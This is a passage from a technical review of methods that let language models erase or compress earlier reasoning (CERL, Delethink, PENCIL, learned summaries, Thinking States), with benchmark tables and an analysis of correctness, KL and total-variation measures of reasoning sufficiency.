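Persistent-state sufficiency holds exactly in this example because the probability of success is the same on both paths. The gap is zero, but the dependence is 16% and the ESR is only 80%. Ding and colleagues call dependence a violation rate for their criterion, but here it comes entirely from chance.

### Results

The main experiments use Qwen3-8B. The tests are two years of AIME mathematics problems, two sets of logic puzzles (ZebraLogic and AutoLogi), graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond), and BFCL-v3, in which a model calls software tools, sometimes over several turns. Ding and colleagues ran each problem 8 times. The averages in the last column are unweighted.

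| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Zebra | AutoLogi | GPQA | BFCL | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 75.9 | 67.1 | 84.8 | 89.0 | 61.9 | 68.0 | 74.5 |
| Erasure, no training | 76.4 | 68.0 | 85.5 | 90.0 | 62.6 | 68.4 | 75.2 |
| Supervised on states only | 78.4 | 68.2 | 85.7 | 90.8 | 62.8 | 68.3 | 75.7 |
| Correctness-only RL | 79.6 | 70.8 | 89.2 | 93.1 | 64.6 | 68.5 | 77.6 |
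| CERL | 82.1 | 74.0 | 92.4 | 94.1 | 67.4 | 76.7 | 81.1 |

CERL had the highest accuracy on every test. Its accuracy gap was −1.5 points, so the model did slightly better without its earlier reasoning. Its ESR was 99.9% and its MSG was 8.5 points.

Tool use improved most, by 8.2 points over correctness-only training, although all the training problems were mathematical. Better states should help most in multi-turn tasks, because these need information to carry over from one turn to the next. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (Wang, Luo et al., 2026) also found that old reasoning was easier to replace once an agent had recorded its results in code, files or tool outputs.

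The larger models gave similar results. Ding and colleagues didn't test them on tool use, so for all three sizes the accuracies below are averages over the other five tests.

| Model | Original | Erasure, no training | CERL | Gap | ESR | MSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 75.7 | 76.5 | 82.0 | −1.5 | 99.9% | 8.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 78.3 | 80.8 | 83.5 | −1.6 | 99.8% | 8.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.7 | 81.9 | 85.7 | −1.8 | 99.8% | 9.1 |

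On AIME 2024, the largest model rose from 81.5% to 87.0%, and on GPQA-Diamond from 68.1% to 73.4%.

The third column weakens the argument that models need this training. Ding and colleagues say that dropping thoughts from an untrained model often makes its accuracy collapse. But their untrained baseline, which erases a fixed proportion of thoughts and then lets the model answer freely, beat the original model on every test at all three sizes. They don't explain which thoughts this baseline erases. It may remove text the model no longer needed, or the model may work the problem out again.

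### Which part of the training matters

Ding and colleagues conclude that training for correct answers alone doesn't produce sufficient states. Yet they report no gap, ESR or MSG for the model with correctness-only training. They explain that this model doesn't alternate between thoughts and states, so there is no matching place to erase. The claim rests instead on versions of CERL with one part removed:

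| Version | Average accuracy | Gap | MSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full CERL | 81.1 | −1.5 | 8.5 |
| No gradual erasure | 77.2 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| No postponement penalty | 75.5 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| Supervised training only | 65.5 | 8.8 | −0.6 |

After supervised training alone, the model's states were no better than no state, and the model was 9 points less accurate than the original. In *Structured Thoughts For Improved Reasoning And Context Pruning*, Sarwar, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) saw a similar loss. When they deleted scratch work from a model with only supervised training, its average score fell from 73.6% to 67.2%. They suggested reinforcement learning with deletion as a remedy, and Kontonis and colleagues recovered most of a comparable loss that way.

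More can be read from these figures with two assumptions: that the accuracies come from the erasure path, as Ding and colleagues' discussion implies, and that the gap and MSG are averages over the same six tests. Adding the gap to the accuracy then gives the full-path accuracy, and subtracting the MSG gives the accuracy of the skip runs:

| Version | Full path | Erasure path | Skip runs |
|---|---|---|---|
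| Full CERL | 79.6 | 81.1 | 72.6 |
| No gradual erasure | 79.8 | 77.2 | 73.7 |
| No postponement penalty | 79.3 | 75.5 | 73.3 |
| Supervised training only | 74.3 | 65.5 | 66.1 |

The three versions with reinforcement learning differ in accuracy mainly on the erasure path. They are almost equally accurate when they keep their thoughts, and also when they have no state. This pattern is better evidence for CERL than the task scores, because it suggests that gradual erasure and the postponement penalty improve the states without making the model generally better at solving problems.

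It still doesn't establish the claim about correctness-only training. None of these versions keeps the thoughts, states and reinforcement learning while rewarding success on the full path. That experiment would change only one thing, and its gap would show whether a model learns to write sufficient states when training doesn't erase its thoughts. Without it, reinforcement learning of any kind could explain some of the improvement from supervised training to CERL. Ding and colleagues also don't compare the training compute of the two methods, and 260 continuations per question is a lot.

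### How much the question supplies

The question is visible on every path, so a small gap may mean only that the model can recompute everything from the question. MSG is meant to detect this. If the model ignored its states and started over, the erasure path would do no better than the skip runs, and MSG would be about zero.

An MSG of 8.5 points rules out that extreme. But the skip runs still reach about 73% accuracy, roughly nine tenths of the erasure path's, so most of these problems didn't require the first state for a correct answer.

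The skip runs evidently include a good deal of reasoning. In Qwen3, an empty thinking block makes the model answer directly, as *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the 32-billion-parameter model averages 42.7% on the same five tests when it answers directly, and 31.0% on AIME 2024. The skip runs score much higher, at about 77% (CERL's 85.7% minus an MSG of 9.1). Training has probably taught the model to open a new thought after the empty one, in which case MSG compares using a state with starting over.

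Starting over takes time, which the postponement penalty is meant to limit. If a good state saves thousands of tokens on a problem the model could have solved without it, MSG doesn't measure that benefit. Comparing the lengths of continuations with and without a state would show the saving, but Ding and colleagues don't report those lengths.

MSG is also measured on a model that is set up to use a state. *Evaluating Compressed Memory* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) shows why this matters in a related setting, where a model stores earlier text as vectors. It compared nine such systems on a task about generated stories. All nine did worse when their memory was removed, but four of them, even with their memory intact, did worse than a comparison model trained without it. A drop after removal therefore shows that a model relies on its memory, but not that the memory made it better.

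CERL does better than the available comparison of that kind, correctness-only training, which reached 77.6% without any states. It is unclear whether the content of the states causes the gain. Oh and colleagues found that one system scored 19.4 on a trivia test with no document, 24.8 with a passage retrieved for a different question, and 29.9 with the right passage, so about half the gain didn't require the right passage. The equivalent test for CERL would give the model a state from another problem, or a fixed sentence, and measure how much of the 8.5-point gain remains.

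### What an ESR of 99.9% requires

The ESR is the most striking result and the hardest to interpret. If full-path accuracy is 79.6%, an ESR of 99.9% means erasure turned a right answer into a wrong one in about 0.08% of cases. By the identity, it corrected a wrong answer in about 1.6%, so the two paths disagreed in fewer than 2% of cases.

Separate random runs of the same model usually disagree much more often than that. Ding and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which leaves the choice of each token partly to chance. Kontonis and colleagues ran the original Qwen3-8B 64 times on each problem from the 2026 AIME. Its average accuracy was 66.8%, but it solved 86.7% of the problems at least once. It must therefore have answered at least a fifth of the problems correctly in some runs and incorrectly in others.

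Suppose a model is always right on 70% of questions, always wrong on 10%, and right half the time on the remaining 20%. Its accuracy is 80%. If erasure has no effect and the experimenter pairs one full-path run with one independent erasure-path run, both are right in 75% of cases. The ESR is then 75/80, or 93.75%. To get an ESR of 99.9% with independent pairs, the model would have to be always right or always wrong on almost every question.

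The gap depends only on each path's average, but dependence and ESR also depend on how the experimenter pairs the runs. As with PNS, the averages determine only a range for each. When both paths are right 80% of the time, dependence can be anywhere from 0 to 20%. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) derives such ranges for the share of people harmed by a change, such as a new version of a website.

There are several ways in which the ESR could have come out so high:

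- **Shared random numbers.** An experimenter can run both paths with the same random seed, so that they choose the same token wherever their probabilities are similar. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, show that this leaves each run's accuracy unchanged on average and alters only the pairing. It would raise the ESR, although two long continuations would probably drift apart after their first different token.
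- **Several tries per question.** If a question counts as solved when any of 8 tries succeeds, the coin-flip questions almost always count as solved on both paths. The ESR in the example above then rises from 93.75% to 99.9%, with no change in the model.
- **States that contain the final answer.** Both paths would then copy it, and the thought could hardly matter by that point.

Ding and colleagues don't explain how they paired the runs. They say that both paths share the same thought and state, which is clear when there is only one erasure. But when a solution has several thoughts, the model writes its second state after reading different contexts on the two paths, so the later states may differ. The paper gives error intervals for the task accuracies but not for the gap, ESR or MSG.

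A more suitable measure would estimate the chance of success on each path separately for every state, then average the drops across all states, counting increases as zero. In Kallus's analysis, this average is the smallest share of harmed cases consistent with the data. It doesn't depend on pairing, and it is zero exactly when persistent-state sufficiency holds for every state, apart from cases too rare to affect the average. It would need many more runs than the 4 per path used in training, because with so few, two identical paths that succeed half the time would show an average drop of about 14 points by chance alone.

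### Why the gap is negative

A negative gap satisfies the definition but needs explaining, since deleting text can't add information. Ding and colleagues suggest that old thoughts contain errors and abandoned branches that distract the model. They don't conclude that erasure in itself improves reasoning.

The training may also explain part of the gap. In the supervised examples, the model never had access to old thoughts while it wrote a new one, and reinforcement learning rewarded success on the erasure path. Contexts that still contain old thoughts are therefore unfamiliar to the trained model, which may lower its accuracy on the full path.

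The handicap can't be severe, because the estimated full-path accuracy of 79.6% is still higher than the accuracy of the original model and the model with correctness-only training. The model with only supervised training had also never continued with old thoughts in view, yet it did 8.8 points better when it could read them. Unfamiliarity could still account for a difference as small as 1.5 points. Training on a mixture of full and erased contexts would make the comparison fairer.

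### Reasoning copied into the state

The simplest way to make a thought safe to delete is to copy it into the state. Erasing the thought then leaves the gap near zero, and MSG is high because the state contains all the work. But the context is no shorter, and the model hasn't separated memory from computation.

The length penalty only partly discourages this. It compares each state with the other 7 under the same thought, so the average penalty in a group is 0.3 whether the states average 20 tokens or 2,000. A state shorter than the others in its group gains an advantage, which should make states shorter over time. But if longer states succeed more often, the gain in correctness can outweigh the penalty, and the formula sets no upper limit on length.

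Even the state in the ball-price example, "x+(x+1)=1.10, so x=0.05", resembles a line of ordinary written reasoning, because it includes both a result and the step that produced it. A reader might want this, since it is easier to check than a bare number.

Ding and colleagues describe an audit that checks a sample of states for copied reasoning, meaning trial and error, self-correction, abandoned branches and scratch work. They also define a measure of how much of the model's text is temporary. They report no figures for either, and no average state length, so their results don't show whether the model learned to write compact records or moved much of its reasoning into the text that the program keeps.

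## Working through long problems with a short carried state

A model can do a long calculation in pieces if each piece records enough information to start the next. To add a column of 1,000 four-digit numbers, it can add ten at a time, write down the running total and its position in the column, and delete the rest of its working, as long as it can still see the column. The total never exceeds seven digits and the position never exceeds four, so the record stays short however long the working becomes.

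If two partial solutions need different continuations, their records must differ, so a record that has to distinguish k such cases needs at least log₂ k bits. For the column, that is about 23 bits for the total and 10 for the position.

A search with backtracking can need a much larger carried state. Suppose a puzzle has ten yes-or-no choices, and the model goes back whenever a combination leads to a contradiction. If it tries combinations in no fixed order, it needs a list of those it has ruled out, which could have up to 1,024 entries. Without the list, it will return to dead ends. But if it takes the choices in a fixed order and always tries yes before no, it only needs to carry its current branch. For example, if the branch has no for choice 1, every combination with yes for choice 1 has already failed.

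### How much memory a calculation needs

Yang, Srebro and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem in *PENCIL* (2025). They define a state function, s, which shortens a text x without affecting what comes next. With π(x) for the next token after x, it has to meet three conditions:

- π(s(x)) = π(x), so the next token stays the same.
- If s(x) = s(x′), then s(x, y) = s(x′, y) for any added text y.
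- s(s(x)) = s(x), so shortening twice changes nothing more.

Together, these guarantee that the machine writes the same tokens from s(x) as from x, however long it continues.

The theorem concerns Turing machines, idealized computers that read and write symbols on a tape. If a machine takes T steps and uses S cells of tape, some transformer of fixed size can compute the same result by writing on the order of T tokens while keeping at most on the order of S tokens in its context. Without erasure, the context grows with T, and T is far larger than S for most calculations.

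A model that rewrote its state after every token would spend most of its time copying, so Yang and colleagues let the text grow until it is more than twice as long as the state that will replace it before erasing it. In total, the model then generates at most about as many tokens rewriting its state as doing new work.

The proof shows that a suitable transformer exists but doesn't show that training will find it. In the experiments, small models learned from the written traces of search algorithms. Markers in the traces showed what to erase, so the models didn't have to discover what to keep. The problems were SAT, which is deciding whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a logical formula; QBF, a harder version that adds "for every" conditions; and Einstein's puzzle, in which the solver uses clues about five houses to work out who owns the fish.

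| Problem | Longest context, nothing erased | Longest context, with erasure |
|---|---|---|
| SAT, 10 variables | 13,804 tokens | 2,507 |
| QBF, 10 variables | 151,661 | 649 |
| Einstein's puzzle, 5 × 5 | 151,192 | 3,335 |

A model with 25 million parameters and a 2,048-token window solved 97% of the Einstein puzzles with erasure and 25% without it. Most of the unerased text didn't fit in the window, so the difference comes from limited memory rather than better reasoning.

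### Delethink

Ordinary reasoning has no markers for what to erase. *The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called Delethink, which simply keeps the end of the text. Unlike CERL, Delethink has no separate committed state, so the last part of the reasoning also serves as the memory.

1. The model reads the question and reasons for up to about 8,000 tokens.
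2. If it hasn't finished, the program clears the context, including the key-value cache.
3. The program starts a new context with the question, the first 100 tokens of reasoning, which may contain a plan, and the last 4,000 or so.
4. The model continues for up to 4,000 more tokens.
5. The program repeats the reset until the model finishes or has used five chunks, which allow about 24,000 tokens in all.

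As in Markovian training, only the words pass from one context to the next.

Training uses GRPO with eight attempts per question. Each attempt is scored only on its outcome, and all its chunks share that score. The carried text is not scored directly, but attempts that end each chunk with useful text should succeed more often, so training should reinforce writing such text. Aghajohari and colleagues switched off the KL penalty, so nothing in the objective keeps the carried text in ordinary language.

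The researchers used Delethink to train R1-Distill, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on about 40,000 mathematics problems, and trained a second copy with the same budget but no resets. Delethink scored higher on three mathematics competitions and about the same or slightly higher on science and programming questions, which neither copy had trained on. A copy trained with only 8,000 tokens of reasoning scored 5.5 points lower than Delethink, so the later chunks were useful. At test time, the copy without resets stopped improving beyond 24,000 tokens, while Delethink kept improving up to 128,000. After another 150 training steps with a budget of 96,000 tokens, Delethink reached 49% on AIME 2024, using 36,000 tokens on average.

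### What the resets save

For a text of n tokens, attention needs about n²/2 comparisons. Resets limit n to the length of a chunk, but the network has to process the carried tokens twice. Leaving out the question, the costs for one attention head are roughly:

| Reasoning length | Comparisons, no resets | Comparisons, Delethink | Tokens processed, no resets | Tokens processed, Delethink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
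| 24,000 | 0.29 billion | 0.16 billion | 24,000 | 40,000 |
| 96,000 | 4.6 billion | 0.74 billion | 96,000 | 184,000 |

Up to about 30,000 tokens, Delethink needs slightly more total computation than reasoning without resets, because much of a network's work grows with the number of tokens rather than the number of comparisons between tokens. But a training step with the 24,000-token budget took 215 seconds with Delethink and 248.5 seconds without resets, because a smaller cache lets each processor generate more text at once.

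The savings grow as the reasoning gets longer. For reasoning that averages roughly 95,000 tokens, Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that training would take 7 months on one H100 processor with Delethink and 27 months without it. They couldn't afford the run without Delethink, so there is no accuracy comparison at that length.

### Untrained models under the same resets

Much of this ability is present before any training with resets. On AIME 2024, resets raised the accuracy of three R1-Distill models without such training from 29.3% to 37.2%, from 54.4% to 64.1%, and from 68.9% to 71.8%. On graduate-level science questions, the changes ranged from −0.5 to +1.9 points. Part of the gain probably comes from the extra length that resets allow, since the ordinary runs stopped at 32,000 tokens. Aghajohari and colleagues suggest that a model with fewer than 8,000 tokens in its context behaves as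 if it had plenty of room left, so it is less likely to stop.

Larger models needed larger chunks. With chunks of 16,000 tokens, gpt-oss-120b and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model kept nearly all their accuracy, but they lost more with chunks of 8,000.

With 8,000-token chunks, cutting the carryover from 7,000 tokens to 1,000 made almost no difference for the R1-Distill models. They evidently restate what they need often enough for it to appear near the end of each chunk. The Qwen3 model did better on mathematics and programming with a larger carryover. The question remained visible in all these runs, and no run had an empty carryover, so it is unclear how well a model could do by starting over in every chunk.

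### When the last tokens aren't enough

A short carryover is likely to fail on crosswords, because every word the model has found constrains the others. Without special training, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3 did about as well with resets as without them on 7 × 7 grids, but worse with resets on 14 × 14 grids. A large grid and its entries may not fit in the carryover, and the model loses a word from an early chunk unless it keeps writing it out again.

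In *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations*, Cao and Xie (2026) found another case in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto goal squares. The model establishes its coordinate system and the goal positions early on. In the runs they inspected, the carried text often left these out, and the model could hardly recover them later.

A written summary can keep such facts however early they appeared. To compare the options, Cao and Xie gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model 64 separate multiplications to do in order. Every 2,048 tokens, a program replaced its reasoning with at most 256 tokens:

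| What the model carries over | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Everything (no cuts) | 46.9% |
| The last 256 tokens | 74.0% |
| The first 100 and last 156 tokens | 70.7% |
| An untrained model's summary and the last 128 tokens | 72.9% |
| A trained model's summary and the last 128 tokens | 82.2% |
| A rule-written note of progress and the last 128 tokens | 87.5% |

These problems are independent, so a model only needs to remember which ones it has finished. The model that kept everything in context still did worst, and its accuracy fell below 5% on the last problems. A long context can therefore do harm even when it contains no mistakes that matter.

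The untrained summaries had a different fault. In one run, the summary presented the current multiplication as if it were a complete problem, and the model solved it and stopped. Only 51.8% of the untrained summaries indicated which problems were done, compared with 90.0% after training. The training rewarded summaries for preserving the solver's next-token predictions and used no correct answers.

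### What a summary can distort

Puzzles show more clearly how much depends on the summary. The solver here is a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a budget of about 32,000 tokens, and the Delethink column uses resets without the reinforcement learning:

| Task | No cuts | Delethink resets | Untrained summary | Trained summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (220 problems) | 40.4% | 44.6% | 45.0% | 46.5% |
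| Zebra (logic) | 48.1% | 52.2% | 51.5% | 54.6% |
| Sokoban | 37.5% | 35.7% | 34.0% | 41.6% |
| Futoshiki | 45.2% | 45.9% | 34.2% | 46.1% |

On futoshiki puzzles, the model scored 11 points lower with untrained summaries. Cao and Xie used fixed programs to list the facts in the reasoning and in each summary. The untrained summaries kept 33% of the facts, and 12.3% of what they stated was missing from the reasoning or contradicted it. After training, the summaries kept 57% of the facts, and the share of missing or contradictory statements fell to 2.4%. In a separate test on AIME problems, training the summarizer only to be brief gave a score of 48.1%, compared with 59.3% for the full method.

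According to *InftyThink+* (2026), copying the end of the reasoning verbatim into the next round avoids summarizing errors that could build up over time, and it lets the model continue from the middle of its own train of thought. Copying also requires no extra generation. However, it can preserve mistakes in the original reasoning.

In *Reasoning Cache* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a model works on a problem in attempts of up to 16,000 tokens. After each attempt, it summarizes its methods and conclusions, deletes the attempt and starts another from only the question and the summary. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 40% on a mathematics competition with a total budget of 16,000 tokens and nearly 70% with 512,000.

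In one example, the task is to find distinct squares that together use each digit from 1 to 9 once, with the smallest possible sum. The summary mentions "extensive trials" and gives 1, 9, 25, 36 and 784 as a candidate answer. The next attempt begins by checking this candidate, and it can succeed even if the summary misdescribes the trials, because it needs only the five numbers. A correct final answer therefore shows that the question and the carried text were enough to finish the task, but not that the text is a faithful account of the earlier reasoning.

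A wrong conclusion can be carried forward in the same way. When Cao and Xie ran this method on futoshiki puzzles, a mistaken "no solution" sometimes entered the summary and reappeared in later attempts. With 128,000 tokens, the method scored about 6 points below their trained summarizer. If it had stopped at the first complete answer, it would have scored nearly 3 points above the summarizer.

### A learned hidden state

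*Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (Amos, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) describes Thinking States, a method that carries reasoning forward as numbers instead of words. The model reads the question a few tokens at a time. After each group, a small added network writes a short thought, such as "15 × 8 = 120". A second network compresses the thought into a fixed-size block of numbers. The program adds this block to the representations of the next few tokens, without putting the thought itself in the main model's context.

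The erasure is partial, because the model can still attend to the earlier parts of the question, and their cached hidden states include the effects of previous thoughts. The method's success therefore doesn't show that the latest block contains everything the model needs.

Carrying a short state between steps works well for tracking quantities that change step by step. A model trained this way on problems with up to 20 updates to a set of variables got 87.2% right on problems with 20 to 100 updates, compared with 35.5% for ordinary chain of thought. On grade-school word problems, it got 42.2% right, compared with 34.1% for a model that answered directly and 60.5% for ordinary chain of thought. It ran 2.7 times as fast as ordinary chain of thought.

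Many of the errors on word problems occur because the model starts calculating before it reads the question. In one problem, a building has 15 floors with 8 units each, three quarters of the units are occupied, and the last sentence asks for the number of unoccupied units on each floor. The model has already calculated that there are 120 units and that 90 are occupied, and it answers 30 instead of 2. When Amos and colleagues repeated the final sentence at the start of each problem the model had got wrong, overall accuracy rose to 48.7%. They changed only the failed problems, so accuracy couldn't have fallen, and the gain might have been smaller if they had changed every problem.

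People can still read the thoughts because a small network writes them as text before compression. But the compressed block is unreadable, so people can't easily tell which parts of a thought it has lost.

### Reasoning between turns in deployed models

The same choice comes up in everyday tool use. After each search or command, the program sends the conversation back to the model, with or without the reasoning from earlier turns. If it leaves the reasoning out, the model's actions and the tools' outputs have to serve as the carried state.

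MiniMax (2025), a Chinese developer, asks users of its M2 model to send the reasoning back. It complained that many applications failed to do so, partly because a widely used OpenAI interface had no way to return it. MiniMax published these scores:

| Benchmark | Reasoning kept | Reasoning dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Tau² (customer service) | 87 | 64 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 44.0 | 31.4 |
| GAIA (assistant tasks) | 75.7 | 67.9 |
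| xBench (agent tasks) | 72.0 | 66.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 69.4 | 67.2 |

The loss is smallest in software repair, where the edited files already record much of the work. This fits what Wang, Luo and colleagues found for agents that save their results.

MiniMax gives no margins of error. It built M2 to continue with its earlier reasoning in view, so dropping that reasoning both removes information and gives the model an unfamiliar kind of input. A model trained to record what it needs before each deletion might lose much less. The company's later technical report, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), again reports consistent gains from keeping the reasoning but gives no figures.

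OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* similarly recommends an interface that preserves reasoning between tool calls. According to The Decoder, the guide reports that switching to this interface and passing on the earlier reasoning raised a score on the Tau benchmark from 73.9% to 78.2%. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI tells developers who don't store the conversation on its servers to send back the relevant output items at each turn.

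A model that keeps everything from earlier steps will eventually fill its context window. In its own BrowseComp tests for the 2026 report, MiniMax deleted all the model's replies and tool results whenever a search had used more than 30% of the maximum context. The newest M2 model scored 77.8 with these deletions, but MiniMax published no score without them.

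## Equal correctness and equal output distributions

Persistent-state sufficiency requires only that erasing the reasoning doesn't lower the chance of a correct result. A stricter condition would require the model to behave exactly as it would have with the reasoning still in view. Ding and colleagues considered this condition and rejected it.

### Three requirements of different strength

Write P for the distribution of continuations on the full path and P′ for the distribution on the erasure path. An event, E, is any set of continuations, such as all those that end in the correct answer or all those that mention a Stanford professor. The possible requirements are:

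- **Equal output distributions:** P′(E) = P(E) for every event E.
- **Equal correctness:** P′(correct) = P(correct).
- **Persistent-state sufficiency:** P′(correct) ≥ P(correct).

Each requirement implies the ones below it but not the ones above it. Individual runs can disagree even when the distributions are equal. In the earlier example, two independent paths were each right 80% of the time. They could have identical distributions and still differ in correctness on 32% of the questions.

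Suppose a model has to work out the dose of a drug. The correct dose is 5 mg, and the model sometimes gives 4 mg or 50 mg instead:

| | 5 mg (correct) | 4 mg | 50 mg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full path | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Erasure path | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The correctness gap is 0, so the model meets Ding and colleagues' criterion. But the distributions differ. Their total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences, is ½ × (0 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. The KL divergence is 0.2 × ln 2 + 0.1 × ln ½, or about 0.069 nats. (A nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms, and equals about 1.44 bits.)

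### A bound in one direction

These quantities always stand in the same order:

correctness gap ≤ total variation ≤ √(KL/2)

*When Context Returns* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026; not the group behind CASE) uses this bound for any event of interest, such as answering correctly. The first inequality holds because total variation is the largest difference in probability for any event, and correctness is only one event. The second is Pinsker's inequality. In the dose example, the three quantities in the bound are 0, 0.1 and 0.19, and "50 mg" is an event with the largest difference in probability.

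A small KL divergence therefore guarantees a small correctness gap, but the KL divergence can be arbitrarily large even when the gap is zero. If the full path gave 4 mg in 30% of cases and never 50 mg, and the erasure path gave 50 mg in 30% of cases and never 4 mg, the gap would still be zero. The total variation would be 0.3, and the KL divergence would be infinite because the erasure path would never give 4 mg, which the full path sometimes does.

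The guarantee is also hard to use for long texts. It ensures a gap of at most one percentage point only if the KL divergence is at most 0.0002 nats. *TokenSqueeze* (2025) derives that the divergence over a whole continuation is the expected sum of the divergences at each token. It uses this to compare what a model writes after an original reasoning step and after a rewritten one. A difference of only 0.002 nats per token adds up to 2 nats over 1,000 tokens, which makes the bound 1, and every gap satisfies that. *TokenSqueeze* sums only a limited window, of 512 tokens for example, which can understate the full divergence because the omitted terms can't be negative.

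Some of the divergence may reflect wording rather than the answer. "Give 5 mg" and "The dose is 5 mg" are different continuations, so a shift in probability from one to the other counts toward the divergence. Comparing the distributions of final answers removes this effect, because grouping outcomes can never increase the KL divergence.

### Follow-up tasks that expose the difference

A test that marks each dose right or wrong can't tell the two paths apart. Other tasks can:

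- A nurse gives whatever dose the model names. Patients get ten times the correct amount twice as often after the erasure.
- A doctor rejects 5 mg and asks for the next most likely answer. The full path favours 4 mg and the erasure path 50 mg.
- A pharmacist asks which doses the model ruled out and why. Only the erased reasoning may contain this.

Taking a majority vote over many runs wouldn't help to find the difference, since 5 mg would win on both paths.

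If a follow-up task depends only on the dose and is scored between 0 and 1, its average scores on the two paths can differ by at most the total variation between the dose distributions. Equal dose distributions therefore guarantee equal average scores on every such task. The pharmacist's question, however, needs more than the dose, so the model's replies to that question must have the same distribution on both paths.

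### Replacing the true distribution with a model's prediction

As explained earlier, the completeness measure, I(Q;A|R), is the average KL divergence of p(A|Q,R) from p(A|R). Written out, it is the average of

log [ p(A|Q,R) / p(A|R) ]

over questions, reasoning and answers.

The difficulty is p(A|R). To compute it, someone would have to collect all the questions that could have led to the same reasoning, weight them by how likely they are, and average the model's answers. A long chain of reasoning usually occurs only once, so this isn't practical. Researchers instead hide the question and let a model predict the answer. With m(A|R) for that prediction, multiplying and dividing by p(A|R) inside the logarithm gives

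average of log [ p(A|Q,R) / m(A|R) ] = I(Q;A|R) + average KL( p(A|R) ‖ m(A|R) )

The last term is the predicting model's own error. It can't be negative, so the estimate is too high unless the prediction is perfect. In the XOR example, the model that copies its stated result has complete reasoning, and I(Q;A|R) is 0. Suppose it copies the result only 90% of the time without the question. The estimate is then log₂(1/0.9), or 0.15 bits, which looks like a small shortcut but is caused by the unfamiliar input.

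Jia and colleagues compute a measure of this kind, the KL direct effect, by masking the question instead of deleting it. The hidden states at the reasoning tokens may still hold parts of the question, so the equation above no longer applies, and the estimate can be too low as well as too high.

### A measure that ranked two models the wrong way round

Jia and colleagues' other KL measure is for necessity. They mask the reasoning instead of the question and compute how far the answer distribution moves:

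KL-Nec = KL( p(A|Q,R) ‖ p(A|Q) )

A high value should mean that the model depends on what it wrote. This was tested on the hinted science questions described earlier, where Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence more often than DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. Like the entropy measure, both gradient shares ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful. KL-Nec differed significantly in the opposite direction, because removing the reasoning changed Qwen3-8B's answers less than DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B's.

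Jia and colleagues conclude that the measure is biased and unreliable by itself. It may instead have been measuring something else. A model that would follow the hint with or without reasoning depends little on its reasoning, even if it writes that it is following the hint. Acknowledging an influence and depending on the text are different properties, and a comparison of only two models cannot separate them.

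KL measures also become unstable when a model is nearly certain of its answer, which is common after reinforcement learning. If the unmasked model gives D with a probability close to 1, the divergence is roughly −ln m(D), where m(D) is the probability of D under the mask:

| Probability of D under the mask | KL divergence (nats) | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
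| 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.99 |
| 0.000001 | 13.8 | Nearly 1 |

The models in the last two rows would almost never answer D, so their visible behaviour is nearly the same, yet one has three times the divergence of the other. In an average, a single case like the last row also outweighs a hundred cases at 0.1 nats. Total variation avoids this problem because it can't exceed 1. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Yu and colleagues use in CIR, avoids it too.

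In one of their code-repair models, Jia and colleagues found that the KL direct effect rose and fell with the entropy of the answer, while the gradient share changed much more smoothly. They still keep the KL measures as a supplement. An outside model can compute them from a transcript when a company doesn't release its model's weights, and on the arithmetic problems with a professor's guess, the direct effect generally separated ordinary training from the four modified methods.

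An outside model is less suitable for measuring necessity. If the outside model can solve the problem from the question alone, removing the reasoning hardly affects its answer, even if the original model needed every step. If it can't, measured necessity is high even for reasoning that the original model wrote after its answer was already fixed.

### What each training target rewards

Training that prepares a model for the erasure needs a target. CERL uses correct results on the erasure path. Markovian training and CASE use the probability of a reference answer. A third option is to imitate the model that can still see the erased text. The dose example shows how these targets differ. The full path again gives the three doses with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the KL divergence is that of the erasure path from the full path:

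| Erasure path | Chance of a correct answer | Log-probability of the reference answer | KL from the full path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.7 | −0.36 | 0 |
| Wrong answers swapped (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) | 0.7 | −0.36 | 0.069 |
| Errors repaired (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.9 | −0.11 | 0.122 |

Correctness and the log-probability of the reference answer both score the repaired version higher than the other two, which they score equally. They differ mainly in how much information each attempt provides for training. A sampled answer is either right or wrong, while the log-probability also shows when the reference answer's probability rises from 1% to 10%. However, the log-probability requires a reference text and gives no credit to an equally good answer that is worded differently.

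Under imitation, the exact copy scores best, and even the version that doubles the number of dangerous doses scores better than the one that repairs most of the errors. Exact imitation would also remove the small advantage that CERL's models gained from erasure, because it would reproduce any mistakes caused by failed attempts in the old text. But imitation doesn't require correct answers, so it can use problems that nobody has solved.

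### Context distillation

Context distillation trains a model to behave without a text as it would with that text in its input. *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) traces the idea to papers by Askell and colleagues in 2021 and Snell and colleagues in 2022. A teacher receives the text and a student doesn't, and training reduces the divergence between their predictions at each token. The two may be the same network with different inputs. The off-policy form compares their predictions on output that the teacher generates. The on-policy form uses the student's output, so the student is also corrected in situations that its own mistakes lead to.

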